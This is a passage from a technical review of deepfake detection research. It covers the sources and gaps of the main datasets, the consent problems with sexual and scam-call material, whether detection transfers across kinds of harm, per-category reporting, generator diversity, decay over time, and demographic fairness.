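|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | YouTube videos | People who appear in them, such as newsreaders | None. Researchers made the fakes for the dataset |
| Celeb-DF | YouTube interviews | 59 celebrities | None. Researchers made the fakes |
| DeepFake Detection Challenge | New recordings, plus internet clips in the private test | Paid actors in the new recordings | None in the new recordings |
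| WildDeepfake | Deepfake videos found online | Mixed | Unsorted |
| DF40 | Mostly FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF | The same people | None. Researchers made the fakes |
| ASVspoof | Mostly speech read aloud | Volunteer speakers | Attacks on voice identification, but no scam calls |
| DeepFake-MIX | Five video platforms, older datasets and new laboratory fakes | People in news, interviews, vlogs and entertainment | Mixed or none |
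| Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Social media and items sent in by users of detection platforms | Mixed | Mixed. The stated concerns are fraud and disinformation |
| Political Deepfakes Incidents Database | Social media | People in political content, mostly American | Political |

"None" is the most common entry because most of these fakes were never used on anyone. Celeb-DF, for example, represents a technique: it puts one celebrity's face into another's interview, and the result isn't sexual and doesn't deceive or defraud anyone. The datasets collected from fakes in circulation do contain harmful items, and a few of those may be sexual, but their makers describe concerns about fraud, disinformation and politics.

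The belief about pornography may come from the field's history. Raza recounts that the Reddit user who gave deepfakes their name in 2017 mainly put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. Later datasets also contain face swaps, often of celebrities, but in interviews and similar footage instead of pornography.

Raza also classified 13 widely cited benchmarks by the threat they address. Ten covered manipulated faces and three covered sound and picture together. None covered intimate images of private people, live calls or content from messaging apps. Raza calls the ten face benchmarks "public-figure" datasets. That label is too narrow, because the ten include the DeepFake Detection Challenge, which used paid actors, but this doesn't change the finding that none of the 13 covered intimate images of private people.

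ASVspoof was not among the 13 because researchers usually classify it as "anti-spoofing" rather than "deepfake detection". Raza objects that both terms refer to much the same threat. Researchers who train on data from one field rarely test on data from the other.

The institute's claim about purpose is no better supported. Raza sorted 438 detection papers from 2017 to 2025 and found 389 that addressed a specific threat. Of these, 276 addressed manipulated faces, 111 addressed audio, and only one was mainly about sexual images of private people.

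Crude keyword rules sorted the papers by title and abstract, and nobody checked a sample by hand, so a paper about celebrity pornography could easily count as face-swap research. The search also found few papers from security and human-computer interaction conferences, where Raza expects more of the work on intimate images to appear. The count of one paper is probably too low, but it would have to be nearly 200 for "most" to hold in this collection.

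So if detectors trained on these datasets fail on new material, an excess of pornography can't be the reason.

### Why sexual content is missing

Interviews were easy to get, and they show a face from the front, in good light, for minutes at a time. This suited early swapping methods, which needed many pictures of each person. Once researchers had trained and compared detectors on this footage, they had a reason to keep using it. They can compare new results on FaceForensics++ with earlier ones, using a familiar metric. Raza points out that a team with its own collection of scam calls or restricted images has to justify the whole evaluation to reviewers.

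The early datasets took YouTube videos without asking. Collecting sexual images the same way would repeat the abuse, because sharing the dataset with another laboratory would mean distributing the images without consent again.

Collecting only images that the people shown have agreed to share is hard too, because you can't tell from an image whether they agreed. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) makes this point by comparing images of adults and children. US law prohibits any sexually explicit depiction of a minor, so law enforcement can build databases of known illegal images, and software such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA can match files against them. A sexually explicit image of an adult may be lawful or abusive depending on what the person agreed to. Someone has to find that out for each image, and the person who knows may be a victim who does not want to discuss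 it.

A training set also needs authentic sexual images, which again raises the question of consent. Without them, nudity would appear only in the generated class, and a detector could learn to treat it as a sign that an image is fake. A service using that detector might then dismiss recordings of real abuse.

Raza thinks researchers can't collect AI-generated child abuse material at all. The laws against holding such images also make it risky to collect sexual images of adults, because someone who downloads sexual images in bulk from an anonymous forum usually can't verify the ages of the people shown.

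Ethical limits apply to making the images as well as collecting them. Hawkins and colleagues had access to thousands of suitable models but decided on ethical grounds not to generate anything with them, and worked from names, tags and descriptions. Research on this subject therefore tends to produce counts instead of shareable datasets. Cui and colleagues did train a small detector for photographs altered to undress the people in them, because a commercial detector often missed pictures in which only the clothing had changed. They used 206 images from their 4chan material, whereas the DeepFake Detection Challenge has more than 100,000 training clips.

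A commercial generator's safety filters may block a researcher's request even when the researcher has ethical approval and the participants consent. Hawkins and colleagues note that output filters make non-consensual depictions harder to produce with closed models, which run only on the developer's servers. Open models run on the user's own computer, where nobody can enforce a filter. Grok's output shows that a commercial service's safeguards can also fail.

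People who make sexual deepfakes choose tools that allow such content. Cui and colleagues attributed about 42% of the 4chan images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open video model. A laboratory dataset built only from filtered commercial services would lack both these generators and the sexual content. DeepFake-MIX includes 150 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 150 videos from Wan 2.1, but Yang and colleagues made them with their own controlled prompts.

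Older tools are scarce because making videos with them takes too long. DF40 contains only 100 videos made with DeepFaceLab, a face-swapping program popular on the early pornographic forums, and all of them are reserved for testing. The program needs separate training for each pair of faces, and Yan and colleagues did not have time to make more videos.

Recordings of cloned-voice scam calls are nearly as hard to collect as obscene material. According to Raza, telephone companies and law enforcement hold them. ASVspoof contains recordings of volunteers reading sentences, a substitute for calls that few researchers can obtain.

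Not everyone would prioritize adding sexual deepfakes to detection datasets. Ding and Suresh point out that many sexual deepfakes harm the person shown even though a watermark or caption says they are fake. Such a victim learns nothing new from a detector that labels the image "generated". Their argument is strongest for decisions about removing an image, which should depend on consent. It is weaker when someone must know what happened, as when a complaints service has to distinguish a fabricated image from a recording of an assault.

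For such cases, Raza proposes testing detectors without releasing the images. A platform or hotline could run outside researchers' detectors on its own files and return only the scores. Adults could also consent to having intimate deepfakes made of them under controlled conditions. Raza treats detecting these as a minimum test for a detector to pass before it is run on a platform's or hotline's real cases.

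## Testing whether detection carries over from one kind of harm to another

A detector receives only the pixels or sound in a file, so a file of a face-swapped speech gets the same score whether someone posts it as a joke or to deceive voters. Leaving sexual images or scam calls out of a training set is therefore a problem only if those files also differ from the training data in ways that change the score.

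### What comes bundled with a harm category

Deepfakes used for different kinds of harm usually differ in form. A scam call is only a voice on a phone line, and Raza notes that telephone compression, narrow bandwidth and the software that fills gaps left by lost data all distort the traces detectors rely on. A political deepfake typically shows the head and shoulders of someone whose speeches are on video. A sexual deepfake shows much more of the body and may start from a single photograph.

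The tools also differ from one kind of harm to another. Ding and Suresh describe nearly 200 "nudifying" programs that are built on open-source models such as DeepFaceLab and DeepNude. DeepNude's makers trained it on pictures of women, and it didn't work on men. On the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied, three quarters of the videos lasted between 5.06 and 8.06 seconds, close to the default clip length of popular video generators. A detector trained on those clips and on longer authentic ones could score well by using length alone.

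Detection also depends on which part of the picture is fake. An undressing tool repaints the clothed areas of a photograph and leaves the face and background unchanged. A detector that crops each picture to the face, as Rössler and colleagues' did, would discard the edited part.

Shortcuts can also come from what the pictures show. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (2026) groups these with collection and processing biases under the term "semantic artifacts". *CO-SPY* (2025) compares detectors that rely on a picture's content with detectors that rely on low-level traces. The content-based detectors withstood compression but did badly on unfamiliar subjects and the latest generators. The trace-based detectors worked well on other generators, but lossy compression damaged the traces. Either type could therefore fail on a new category of harm. A content-based detector might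 fail because its training data contained no nudity, and a trace-based one because people had forwarded the files through several messaging apps.

### When only the subject changes

Dogoulis, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Synthetically Generated Image Detection in Cross-Concept Settings*, measured the effect of subject with harmless pictures. They trained a standard network on authentic and generated images of one subject, such as churches, then tested it on authentic and generated images of others. The type of generator stayed the same throughout each grid: StyleGAN2 in one and Latent Diffusion, an early diffusion model, in the other. These are the AUCs, averaged over three training runs:

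| Generator | Trained on | Tested on faces | On churches | On animals | On bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | Faces | 1.000 | 0.775 | 0.891 | – |
| StyleGAN2 | Churches | 0.537 | 1.000 | 0.586 | – |
| StyleGAN2 | Animals | 0.618 | 0.891 | 1.000 | – |
| Latent Diffusion | Faces | 1.000 | 0.667 | – | 0.644 |
| Latent Diffusion | Churches | 0.542 | 1.000 | – | 0.963 |
| Latent Diffusion | Bedrooms | 0.521 | 0.997 | – | 0.963 |

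Detectors trained on images of churches were barely better than guessing on images of faces, while those trained on faces did noticeably better on churches. Testing transfer in one direction therefore can't replace testing it in the other.

The near-perfect transfer between churches and bedrooms is suspicious, though, because both sets of authentic pictures came from the same collection, LSUN, whereas the faces and animals came from two others. The detectors may have learned how each collection processed its files. Each subject also had a separately trained copy of the generator, and those copies may leave different traces. The grid shows that detection can collapse when the subject changes, but it doesn't prove that the subject is the cause.

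*Artifact Feature Purification for Cross-domain Detection of AI-generated Images* (2024) tested a detector designed to separate generation traces from image content. The detector was trained on images from three generators, covering the varied subjects of the ImageNet collection. Its average accuracy was only 0.1% lower on images of bedrooms made with the corresponding generators. Both the design and the varied training subjects may have helped, the latter because the detector could not use any single kind of scene as a shortcut.

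### Explicit and violent images

Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) tested detectors directly on harmful content in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*. They used an open language model to rewrite the captions of news photographs as prompts for sexual content, gore, harmful stereotypes, self-harm and hate speech. They then generated images from both the original and the rewritten captions with five open image models. Three were general-purpose models (SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev), and two were community adaptations of Stable Diffusion models, AbsoluteReality and Juggernaut-XL, advertised as able to produce sexual images.

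Eight people rated a sample of 1,500 pictures, about 250 for each of the six kinds of prompt. They judged how severe the harmful content was on a four-step scale from safe to extreme, and every picture got at least four ratings. The prompts often failed to produce the intended content. Of the pictures from sexual prompts, 47.6% were at least mildly sexual, while 89.2% of those from gore prompts were at least mildly violent.

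The researchers then ran detectors on the rated pictures. SPAI models the frequency patterns of authentic photographs and looks for departures from them. RINE builds on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, and NPR examines relationships between neighbouring pixels that a generator's upscaling steps leave behind. The basic versions had trained on Stable Diffusion pictures made from the captions of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The other versions had also trained on pictures from social media, some of them explicit. The table gives the average score for each group of pictures, as a percentage:

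| Most severe content | SPAI | SPAI with social media | RINE | RINE with social media | NPR | NPR with social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 87.6 | 81.4 | 57.5 | 74.7 | 34.4 | 60.0 |
| Mild | 88.6 | 97.0 | 55.8 | 87.6 | 32.5 | 66.9 |
| Moderate | 84.9 | 95.8 | 54.4 | 87.3 | 26.4 | 67.8 |
| Extreme | 79.9 | 97.3 | 48.9 | 88.9 | 24.4 | 73.1 |

The basic versions of all three detectors gave lower scores to extreme pictures than to safe ones, as did a fourth detector, DeFake, whose average fell from 77.9% to 67.0%. The three versions trained with social-media data gave higher scores to the extreme pictures. Both versions of each detector scored the same pictures, so the extreme ones can't simply be harder for every detector, and training data must explain at least part of the difference.

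Giakoumoglou and colleagues conclude that detectors trained only on harmless content are less reliable on explicit images. Their table supports a weaker claim because it reports average scores, not the share of images detected, although the paper describes NPR's rise from 60.0% to 73.1% as a rise in "detection rates". An average score can fall by eight points because every image scores slightly lower but is still flagged, or because one image in twelve drops to almost zero and is missed.

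The severity groups also pool all five harms. The ratings imply about 174 pictures with extreme violence but only about 17 with extreme sexual content, so the table is better evidence about gore than about pornography.

The mix of generators also changes between the groups. Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced violent pictures from 98% of the gore prompts, compared with 74% for SDXL, so violent pictures come disproportionately from Stable Diffusion 3.5. If a detector does poorly on pictures from that generator, its score will fall as severity rises, whatever the pictures show.

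The retrained versions' scores don't rise steadily with severity either. SPAI's average jumps from 81.4% on safe pictures to 97.0% on mild ones, then stays flat. Mild pictures contain only hints of harmful content, so explicitness is a poor explanation for the jump. Style may explain it better. Raters found 63.3% of FLUX.1-dev's safe pictures clearly realistic, compared with 30.9% of its harmful ones, and social-media collections of AI pictures contain plenty of stylised art.

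All 1,500 test pictures were generated, so the experiment can't measure how often a program wrongly labels authentic pictures as fake. A program that labeled every nude or bloody picture as fake would get a perfect score on the harmful groups.

The retrained detectors could have learned that rule. Their training followed a recipe from Konstantinidou, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), who paired 600,000 generated pictures from Twitter with 600,000 photographs from OpenImages, a general collection, in *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*. The paper describes no attempt to match the two halves by subject. The Twitter pictures came from a dataset that Chen and Zou (2023) gathered through hashtags such as #aiart for *TWIGMA*. It includes a distinct group of pictures in styles such as anime, often unsuitable for work. When Chen and Zou sorted several collections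 into four groups by content, ordinary web pictures dominated one group and the generated pictures fell into the other three. A detector could learn to separate generated pictures from photographs in such data largely by subject and style.

Training on social-media images does improve detection on ordinary material. Konstantinidou and colleagues tested detectors on 5,000 generated images and 5,000 authentic ones from verified accounts on four platforms. With the larger mixed training set, RINE's AUC rose from 0.835 to 0.982 and SPAI's from 0.789 to 0.981. A detector can't achieve these gains by flagging every image. But verified accounts on sites such as LinkedIn and Facebook rarely post nudity, so the false positive rate on authentic sexual images remains unknown.

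### From sexual deepfakes to other harms, and back

Nguyen, Yamagishi and Echizen (2023), in *How Close Are Other Computer Vision Tasks to Deepfake Detection?*, adapted 17 existing vision networks to detect deepfakes, using about 26,000 faces from FaceForensics++, Celeb-DF, the DeepFake Detection Challenge and similar sources. On new pictures from the same sources, 16 of the 17 had equal error rates between 13% and 17%. The detectors performed poorly on a separate set whose fakes included faces from pornographic videos.

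Nudity can't be the reason, because those fakes were cropped faces. The videos came from other sources and were processed differently, and the authentic faces in this test came from a face-recognition collection absent from the training data. The set had only 200 fakes and 200 authentic pictures. The result fits the idea that a harm category affects detection through other features its fakes tend to share, such as their source and processing.

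Nobody seems to have run the reverse experiment, training a detector on sexual deepfakes and testing it on political or fraudulent ones. The 438 papers that Raza reviewed contained essentially no evidence of transfer between harm categories. The claim that pornographic training data makes detectors generalise poorly therefore seems not to have been tested directly. The closest evidence is indirect and suggests the opposite. Training on the Twitter pictures, which included sexual ones, improved detection of ordinary pictures. However, the Twitter pictures were varied and came from many generators, so this result doesn't show what a purely pornographic training set would do.

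*Fit for Purpose?* tested academic, government and commercial detectors on political deepfakes from social media. All of them struggled, although the paid ones did better than the free ones. These results don't show whether detection carries over from one kind of harm to another either, because the comparison didn't isolate the effect of political content. The deepfakes had also undergone real-world processing and were made with tools from several years.

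### A perfect score on 42 images

Cui and colleagues trained their small undressing detector on a single harm category. They collected 103 pairs of images, each an original photograph and its undressed version. They used 164 of the 206 images for training and the other 42 for validation. The detector classified all 42 correctly.

Pairing was a good idea because both versions show the same person in the same room, so a detector can't use the face or background to identify the fake. But the photographs posted with requests on this board are usually not explicit, so the detector could probably use clothing instead. A detector that had learned only to recognise nudity could have got the same perfect score.

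Cui and colleagues then ran the detector where that shortcut would do the most damage, on images that a nudity filter had classified as explicit and a commercial detector had classified as authentic. This run flagged 2,363 images as generated, about 15% of all the generated sexual images in their count. Some of those may be genuine nude photographs. The threads often contain the original photograph, so a researcher could estimate how many by searching for the originals of a few hundred flagged images.

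Forty-two images would be too few even without the clothing problem. If half were authentic and the detector classified all 21 correctly, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 13% (at 95% confidence), which would mean wrongly flagging 130 of every 1,000 genuine nude photographs. The researchers also stopped training early to avoid overfitting. This normally means using the validation images to decide when to stop, so those images can't also serve as a test set.

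A tiny test set can still expose a bad detector. Missing 10 of the 21 fakes would have been enough to reject this one. The perfect score suggests that undressed pictures differ from their originals in a way a small network can learn, which made the detector worth testing further. But the score doesn't show that the detector works on other editing tools, other websites or authentic nudity, let alone on political fakes.

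### A cleaner experiment

Researchers could use still images of consenting adults to separate the harm category from most of the factors that usually vary with it. Suppose 600 volunteers each provide an authentic intimate photograph, one from a staged political event and one from a genuine advertisement. A single image editor, with fixed weights and settings, then makes a fake of each kind for every volunteer. All the files go through the same resizing and compression. Every person appears in both real and fake images in all three categories, so a detector cannot use identity, sex or camera to tell real from fake.

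The researchers would put each volunteer entirely in training or entirely in testing. They would train one detector per category and a fourth on an equal mixture of the three, using the same number of images each time, and test all four on every category. For each detector and test category, they would report the AUC and the true and false positive rates at a fixed threshold. If the AUC holds up while the rates change, the detector still ranks the images well and mainly needs a new threshold. If the AUC falls too, the detector has become worse at telling real images from generated ones.

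The most informative comparison is between detectors trained on different categories and tested on the same one. Intimate images may be harder for every detector, so a low score on them doesn't by itself prove that detection failed to carry over. But if a detector trained on intimate images catches 90% of the intimate fakes and one trained on political images catches 60%, the gap does show a failure to carry over. Each combination of training and test categories also needs several training runs, because chance can move the results by a few points.

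A second round should change the generator and keep the category fixed. If recall drops three points on a new category and thirty on a new generator, a team with a limited budget should collect from more generators before more categories. *How Generalizable are Deepfake Image Detectors?* (2023) used a similar method to find out what detectors had learned. It used one test set made with the same forgery method as the training data, and others that showed the same people but were made with different methods. If a detector fails on most new data but does unusually well on one of these sets, it has probably learned the property that the set shares with the training data.

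Such a controlled grid leaves out the real differences between harms, which a platform has to deal with. A further test should use each category's usual tools and processing, with authentic items from the places where the fakes appear. Holiday photographs, for example, are the wrong comparison for sexual deepfakes. *MIRAGE* (2025) makes the same point about generated images in general, arguing that they circulate in the same feeds and communities as authentic ones, so a detector must separate the two in that setting. Voice calls need their own grid because an image detector can't process them.

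### Reporting results for each category

A single recall figure can hide the failure that a category test is supposed to find. Take an invented detector that catches 95% of fakes in category A and 40% in category B. If A makes up 90% of the fakes in the test, overall recall is:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%

The same detector's recall is 67.5% if the two categories are equally common, but 45.5% if B makes up 90% of the mix.

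Reports should therefore give recall for each category, along with the number of items used to measure it. Users can then weight these figures by the mix of categories in their own stream. An average that weights all categories equally is better than one dominated by the largest category, but it still reflects an even mix that may not occur in any real stream.

The counts matter because rare categories often contain very few items. If a detector catches 8 of 20 fakes, its measured recall is 40%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 20% to 60%. With 100 fakes, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, and reducing it to five points takes around 370 fakes.

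False positive rates need the same breakdown. Suppose 2% of the authentic test images are sexual, and a detector wrongly flags 60% of those but 1% of everything else. Its overall false positive rate is only about 2.2%, but it would be useless to a service that handles complaints about intimate images.

### Testing on material that researchers can't hold

Much of the material needed for these breakdowns can't leave the organisation that holds it, though some datasets are available on restricted terms. Giakoumoglou and colleagues don't publish their images but may give vetted researchers access under an agreement that forbids redistribution. Cui and colleagues released their code and offer anonymised metadata such as dates, target types and probable generators. Other researchers can use the metadata to check the counts, but they can't run an image detector on it.

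When data cannot be shared even under restrictions, researchers have to send the detector to whoever holds the data, as Raza suggests. A researcher could give a hotline or platform a self-contained copy with the threshold already set. Authorised staff would run it on a machine with no internet connection and return the number of fakes caught, fakes missed, authentic items flagged and authentic items passed in each category. These counts are enough to calculate recall and the false positive rate. If staff also returned the detector's scores, without names or files, the researcher could calculate an AUC.

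The test result depends on how the organisation knows which files are fake. If its labels came from another detector, the test measures how often the two detectors agree. Better evidence would be the original photograph, a confession or a police finding, but files with such evidence may be unusually easy to classify. A hotline's files also include only what people report.

Outside researchers can't see the files a detector gets wrong, so they may never learn that it reacts to nudity or to a website's watermark. Staff could tag each file with a few agreed properties, such as nudity, visible text, file format and whether the face is original, and report the number of errors for each. They would have to withhold counts for very small groups to protect the people shown. The organisation should also limit how often a developer can submit new versions, since someone who keeps adjusting a detector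 after each result will eventually fit it to the hidden test.

Raza also mentions federated benchmarking, in which several organisations run the same test and share only the results. This would cover more sources and enlarge small categories, but the organisations would first have to agree on labels. Their results should also be kept separate. If a detector catches 180 of 200 files from one hotline and 30 of 100 from another, the pooled recall of 70% hides the difference between 90% at the first and 30% at the second.

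Cropping sexual images to the face, as in the dataset Nguyen and colleagues used, reduces how much sexual content researchers have to view. But it doesn't resolve the question of consent, and researchers can't use a cropped dataset to test whether a detector catches images altered to undress someone.

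## Choosing generators, people and recording conditions

A designer who knows the setting and the harms still has to choose the generators, the people and the condition of the files. Every extra generator takes money and labour that could have gone into more people or languages, so the designer needs to know which kinds of variety change a detector's results, and by how much.

### Many generators or many images

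*SSAFE* (2026) trained a detector on several image collections and tested it on a set that includes pictures from 28 recent generators. The largest training set had 288,000 images from only two generation methods, and the smallest had 10,000 images from eight. After training on the largest set, the detector caught 68.9% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 72.7% of those from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. After training on the smallest, it caught 99.0% and 94.2%.

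Training on more generation methods did not always help. With a third set of 50,000 images from 35 methods, the detector caught every GPT-Image-1 picture but only 70.4% of those from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. The sets probably also differed in their authentic images and file handling, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of generators.

Simply adding more training images helps little, partly because a detector soon learns most of what it can from a single generator's fakes. *MiraGe* (a 2025 paper on a detector, not the similarly named benchmark) took all its training fakes from one GAN. Accuracy rose sharply as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, then levelled off or dipped slightly as it grew to 200,000.

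Adding generators of the same type can even make a detector worse on other types. In *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (2026), a simple classifier built on CLIP got better at detecting GAN images as its training data included more GANs, but much worse at detecting images from diffusion models. A dataset with five GANs may therefore be less diverse than one with a GAN and a diffusion model.

### The Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS benchmark

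Few test sets favour breadth as strongly as the Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS benchmark, or MNW. Roca, Postiglione and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics*, describe the version launched in July 2025. It had 250 images from each of 43 image generators, from DALL-E 2 to Midjourney 7. It also had 10 clips from each of 13 video generators and 10 from each of 14 systems for making deepfake videos of a speaker. (The printed lists don't quite match these counts: they name 44 image generators and 12 deepfake systems.)

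For audio, the team used 40 voice-generation methods dating from 2017 to 2025. Each method produced 250 clips from the transcripts of VCTK, a collection of English speech. The team used a toolkit's official voices if it had them, and otherwise cloned the voice of one of 206 dead people, whom research-ethics boards do not have to protect. The team then made three altered copies of each of the 10,000 clips, one with random noise, one with background sounds and one with the timing stretched. Three quarters of the resulting 40,000 clips are therefore altered copies.

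Roca and colleagues kept the visual part of their dataset small because they thought a few items per generator were enough to evaluate a detector, and because they wanted to discourage developers from training on the data. The licence also forbids such training. Needing only a few items per generator also let them include services that work only through a website, where someone has to make each item by hand.

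For images, 250 is a reasonable number, but 10 videos are too few to judge any single generator. If a detector catches 8 of 10 clips, its true recall could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Roca and colleagues point out that 10 videos contain roughly 1,200 frames, but frames from one clip share a scene and a face, so they are far from 1,200 separate tests. The listed deepfake systems all animate a mouth or a whole head, and none swaps faces. The team generated every item in this part of the benchmark, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

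The benchmark has since grown. It was last updated in spring 2026, according to its project page, *Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS Benchmark for AI and Deepfake Detection*. A copy on Hugging Face, *MNW Benchmark Dataset*, lists 15,250 images, which would mean 61 generators or variants if each still has 250. According to daily.dev's summary of an *IEEE Spectrum* article, updates will come every spring and autumn.

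### Why a test needs breadth and training needs both

Yan and colleagues' DF40 has about as many methods as the image part of MNW but far more items from most of them, because it serves for training as well as testing. To see why a test can do with less depth, consider the detector that learned from 288,000 images. Across eight of the generators in its test, its recall ranged from 68.9% to 90.9%, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Let *s* be that spread, *G* the number of generators in a test, *N* the total number of generated items and *r* the average recall. If the generators are a random sample of those in use and contribute equally, the uncertainty in the average is:

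**standard error = √( *s*² / *G* + *r*(1 − *r*) / *N* )**

The margin of error (1.96 standard errors) is about 5.6 points with 10,000 images from 10 generators, and 2.9 with the same number of images from 40 generators. Collecting a million images from the original 10 would barely reduce it, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the choice of generators. However, real lists of generators are not random samples. MNW has three versions each of Midjourney and Adobe Firefly, which probably resemble each other more than three unrelated generators would.

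A sample of 250 pictures can show that a detector misses a generator's output, but may be too few to train the detector to recognise that generator's traces across many subjects, sizes and styles. For training, the Community Forensics collection offers both many generators and many images. *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes* (2025) describes it as 5.4 million images from 12 GANs, 3 diffusion models that work directly on pixels and about 4,000 that work on compressed images. Nearly all the models belong to that last family, so the collection is less varied than the total suggests. Researchers trained their detector on a 550,000-image version and tested it on six benchmarks, where more than half of the generators were absent from the training data.

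No collection is likely to keep up with every generator. In *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detection methods as released on 2.6 million images from 291 generators. The best reached 75.0% accuracy and the worst 37.5%. A training set should therefore start with a few thousand items from each major generator family, then add smaller samples from many other generators. The test set should include generators absent from the training set.

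The generators also need to cover different kinds of forgery. Yang and colleagues, who built DeepFake-MIX, detected 93.7% of the face swaps made with DeepFaceLab, which replaces only the face area, but 81.8% of those made with SimSwap and 79.3% of those made with FaceDancer, which both redraw the whole picture.

Inpainting, in which a model redraws only a selected part of a photograph, is another gap. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 600 generated or edited pictures connected with news events and compared some of the edits with the original photographs. In some cases, most detectors correctly accepted the original but missed a local change to it. MNW includes two sets of inpainted pictures for this reason.

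### How quickly training data goes out of date

In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) at the Alan Turing Institute tested how well a detector handles newer fakes. They used DeepSpeak, a collection of webcam recordings and deepfakes made from them. Its first version came out in August 2024, and its makers generated the second in April 2025. Each version shows about 200 people, but no one appears in both test sets, and the versions do not share any exact generation engine.

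The detector had two stages. One network examined faces cropped from up to 50 frames of a video, and a second looked at how the features it had extracted changed over time. Richings and colleagues trained the detector separately on each version and tested it on both:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUC | Fakes caught | Authentic videos wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 version | 2024 version | 0.997 | 98.7% | 2.7% |
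| 2024 version | 2025 version | 0.902 | 64.2% | 4.2% |
| 2025 version | 2025 version | 0.998 | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| 2025 version | 2024 version | 0.945 | 97.8% | 24.2% |

The detector trained on the older data lost 34.5 points of recall on the newer fakes. Richings and colleagues attribute the loss to about six months of progress in deepfake technology, but the two versions also contain different kinds of fakes. Avatar deepfakes, which animate a single still picture, make up 729 of the 1,416 newer test fakes (51%) and none of the older ones. The detector missed about 507 of the newer fakes, so avatars alone could account for every miss.

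A new dataset can also contain fakes made with older tools. The 2025 version includes swaps made with SimSwap, which came out in 2020. Part of the loss therefore comes from tools that were unfamiliar rather than new.

The study's accuracy and precision figures are less dependable than its recall because, unlike recall, they depend on the ratio of fake to authentic videos, which is unclear. The study lists 1,863 authentic videos and 1,416 fakes in the newer test set, but the published accuracy of 69.5% fits only if there were about five fakes for every authentic video. With the listed numbers, the same detector's accuracy would have been about 82%.

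Detectors trained on newer data can also fail on older videos. The detector trained on the 2025 version still caught almost all the older fakes, but it wrongly flagged nearly a quarter of the older authentic videos. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026), in *The DeepSpeak Dataset*, found a worse case when they updated existing detectors with DeepSpeak data. One detector, GenConViT, then did well on DeepSpeak but flagged more than 90% of the authentic videos in its original test set. Training sets should therefore combine new data with old, at least while people still use the older deepfake tools.

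With data from only a few dozen new people, Richings and colleagues got better results by adjusting the detector they had trained on the older version than by starting from a general image-recognition network. With about 100 or more new people, starting from the general network worked better. They did not test whether 100 people of varied age, sex and ethnicity would be more useful than 100 similar people.

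A loss of 34 points in half a year shows that an annual test may come too late, although two snapshots aren't enough to establish a rate of decay or predict the loss over the next half-year. A sensible routine is to check the detector whenever a widely used generator appears and to renew the test set every six months. MNW's planned schedule matches that, and Barrington and colleagues expect to release one or two new datasets a year.

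*OpenFake* (2025) describes a continuous alternative, a public website where people submit generated images and try to fool a live detector. The site checks that each image matches its prompt and adds the hard cases to the dataset. This finds weaknesses quickly, but it selects images that one detector gets wrong, so these images shouldn't replace an ordinary sample.

### Whose faces the data shows

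A detector's average score can hide large differences between groups of people. According to *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (2026), reported average AUCs for detectors are usually above 0.98. Yet on AI-Face, a benchmark with demographic labels, the largest gap between any two skin-tone groups in a standard network's true or false positive rate was 8.3 points. For two detectors designed to be fair, the largest gaps were still 12.1 and 9.5 points between groups defined by both sex and skin tone.

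These gaps matter most on authentic material, where an error amounts to accusing someone of forgery. *FairReL* (2026) compares false positive rates for six groups, using a standard Xception network and the same threshold for all. The detector wrongly flagged authentic faces of Black women at the highest rate.

Skewed training data is a likely cause. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarises a 2021 study by Trinh and Liu, who found sizeable error gaps between racial groups in three popular detectors. They also found that the people in the training datasets were overwhelmingly white, which can lead a detector to associate a face's appearance with being fake. In *Intersectional Invariant Learning*, maps of the pixels that influenced the detectors show that some detectors responded to broad areas of skin on authentic faces, which fits that explanation.

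Age has received less attention than race and sex. *Age-Diverse Deepfake Dataset* (2025) reviews an audit of FaceForensics++, Celeb-DF, the DeepFake Detection Challenge and two other datasets. The audit found imbalances in age, sex, skin colour and other features, and biased performance in three common detectors. The review also reports that detectors trained on skewed data do worse on under-represented groups even when their overall accuracy is high.

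Adding generators to a dataset can unbalance its mix of people. *Time to Fake It* (2026) arranges images from AI-Face into 11 subsets ordered by the age of their generators, and labels them by age group, sex and skin tone on a ten-step scale. The mix of people changes substantially from one subset to the next, and updating a detector one subset at a time makes it more unfair. A designer should therefore check the mix of people within each generator's images and within each class, as well as in the whole dataset.

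DeepSpeak is a useful example of how to recruit people. Barrington and colleagues found 500 participants through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid volunteers. The participants agreed to appear in a public dataset and recorded themselves on their own equipment, so the recordings cover a range of cameras and rooms. Each received $7 for responding to 32 to 35 prompts by reading a sentence, speaking freely or performing an action. The researchers paired people who looked alike to make the face swaps convincing. The researchers say they will not knowingly license the data to anyone building deepfake generators.

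The sample is balanced by sex, with 256 men and 235 women, but less so in other ways. Of the 500 people, 362 identified as white, 87 as Black and 45 as Asian (some chose more than one). All were native English speakers living in the United States. Their ages ranged from 18 to 75, but the average was 38 with a standard deviation of 11.5, so there can't be many older people in the sample.

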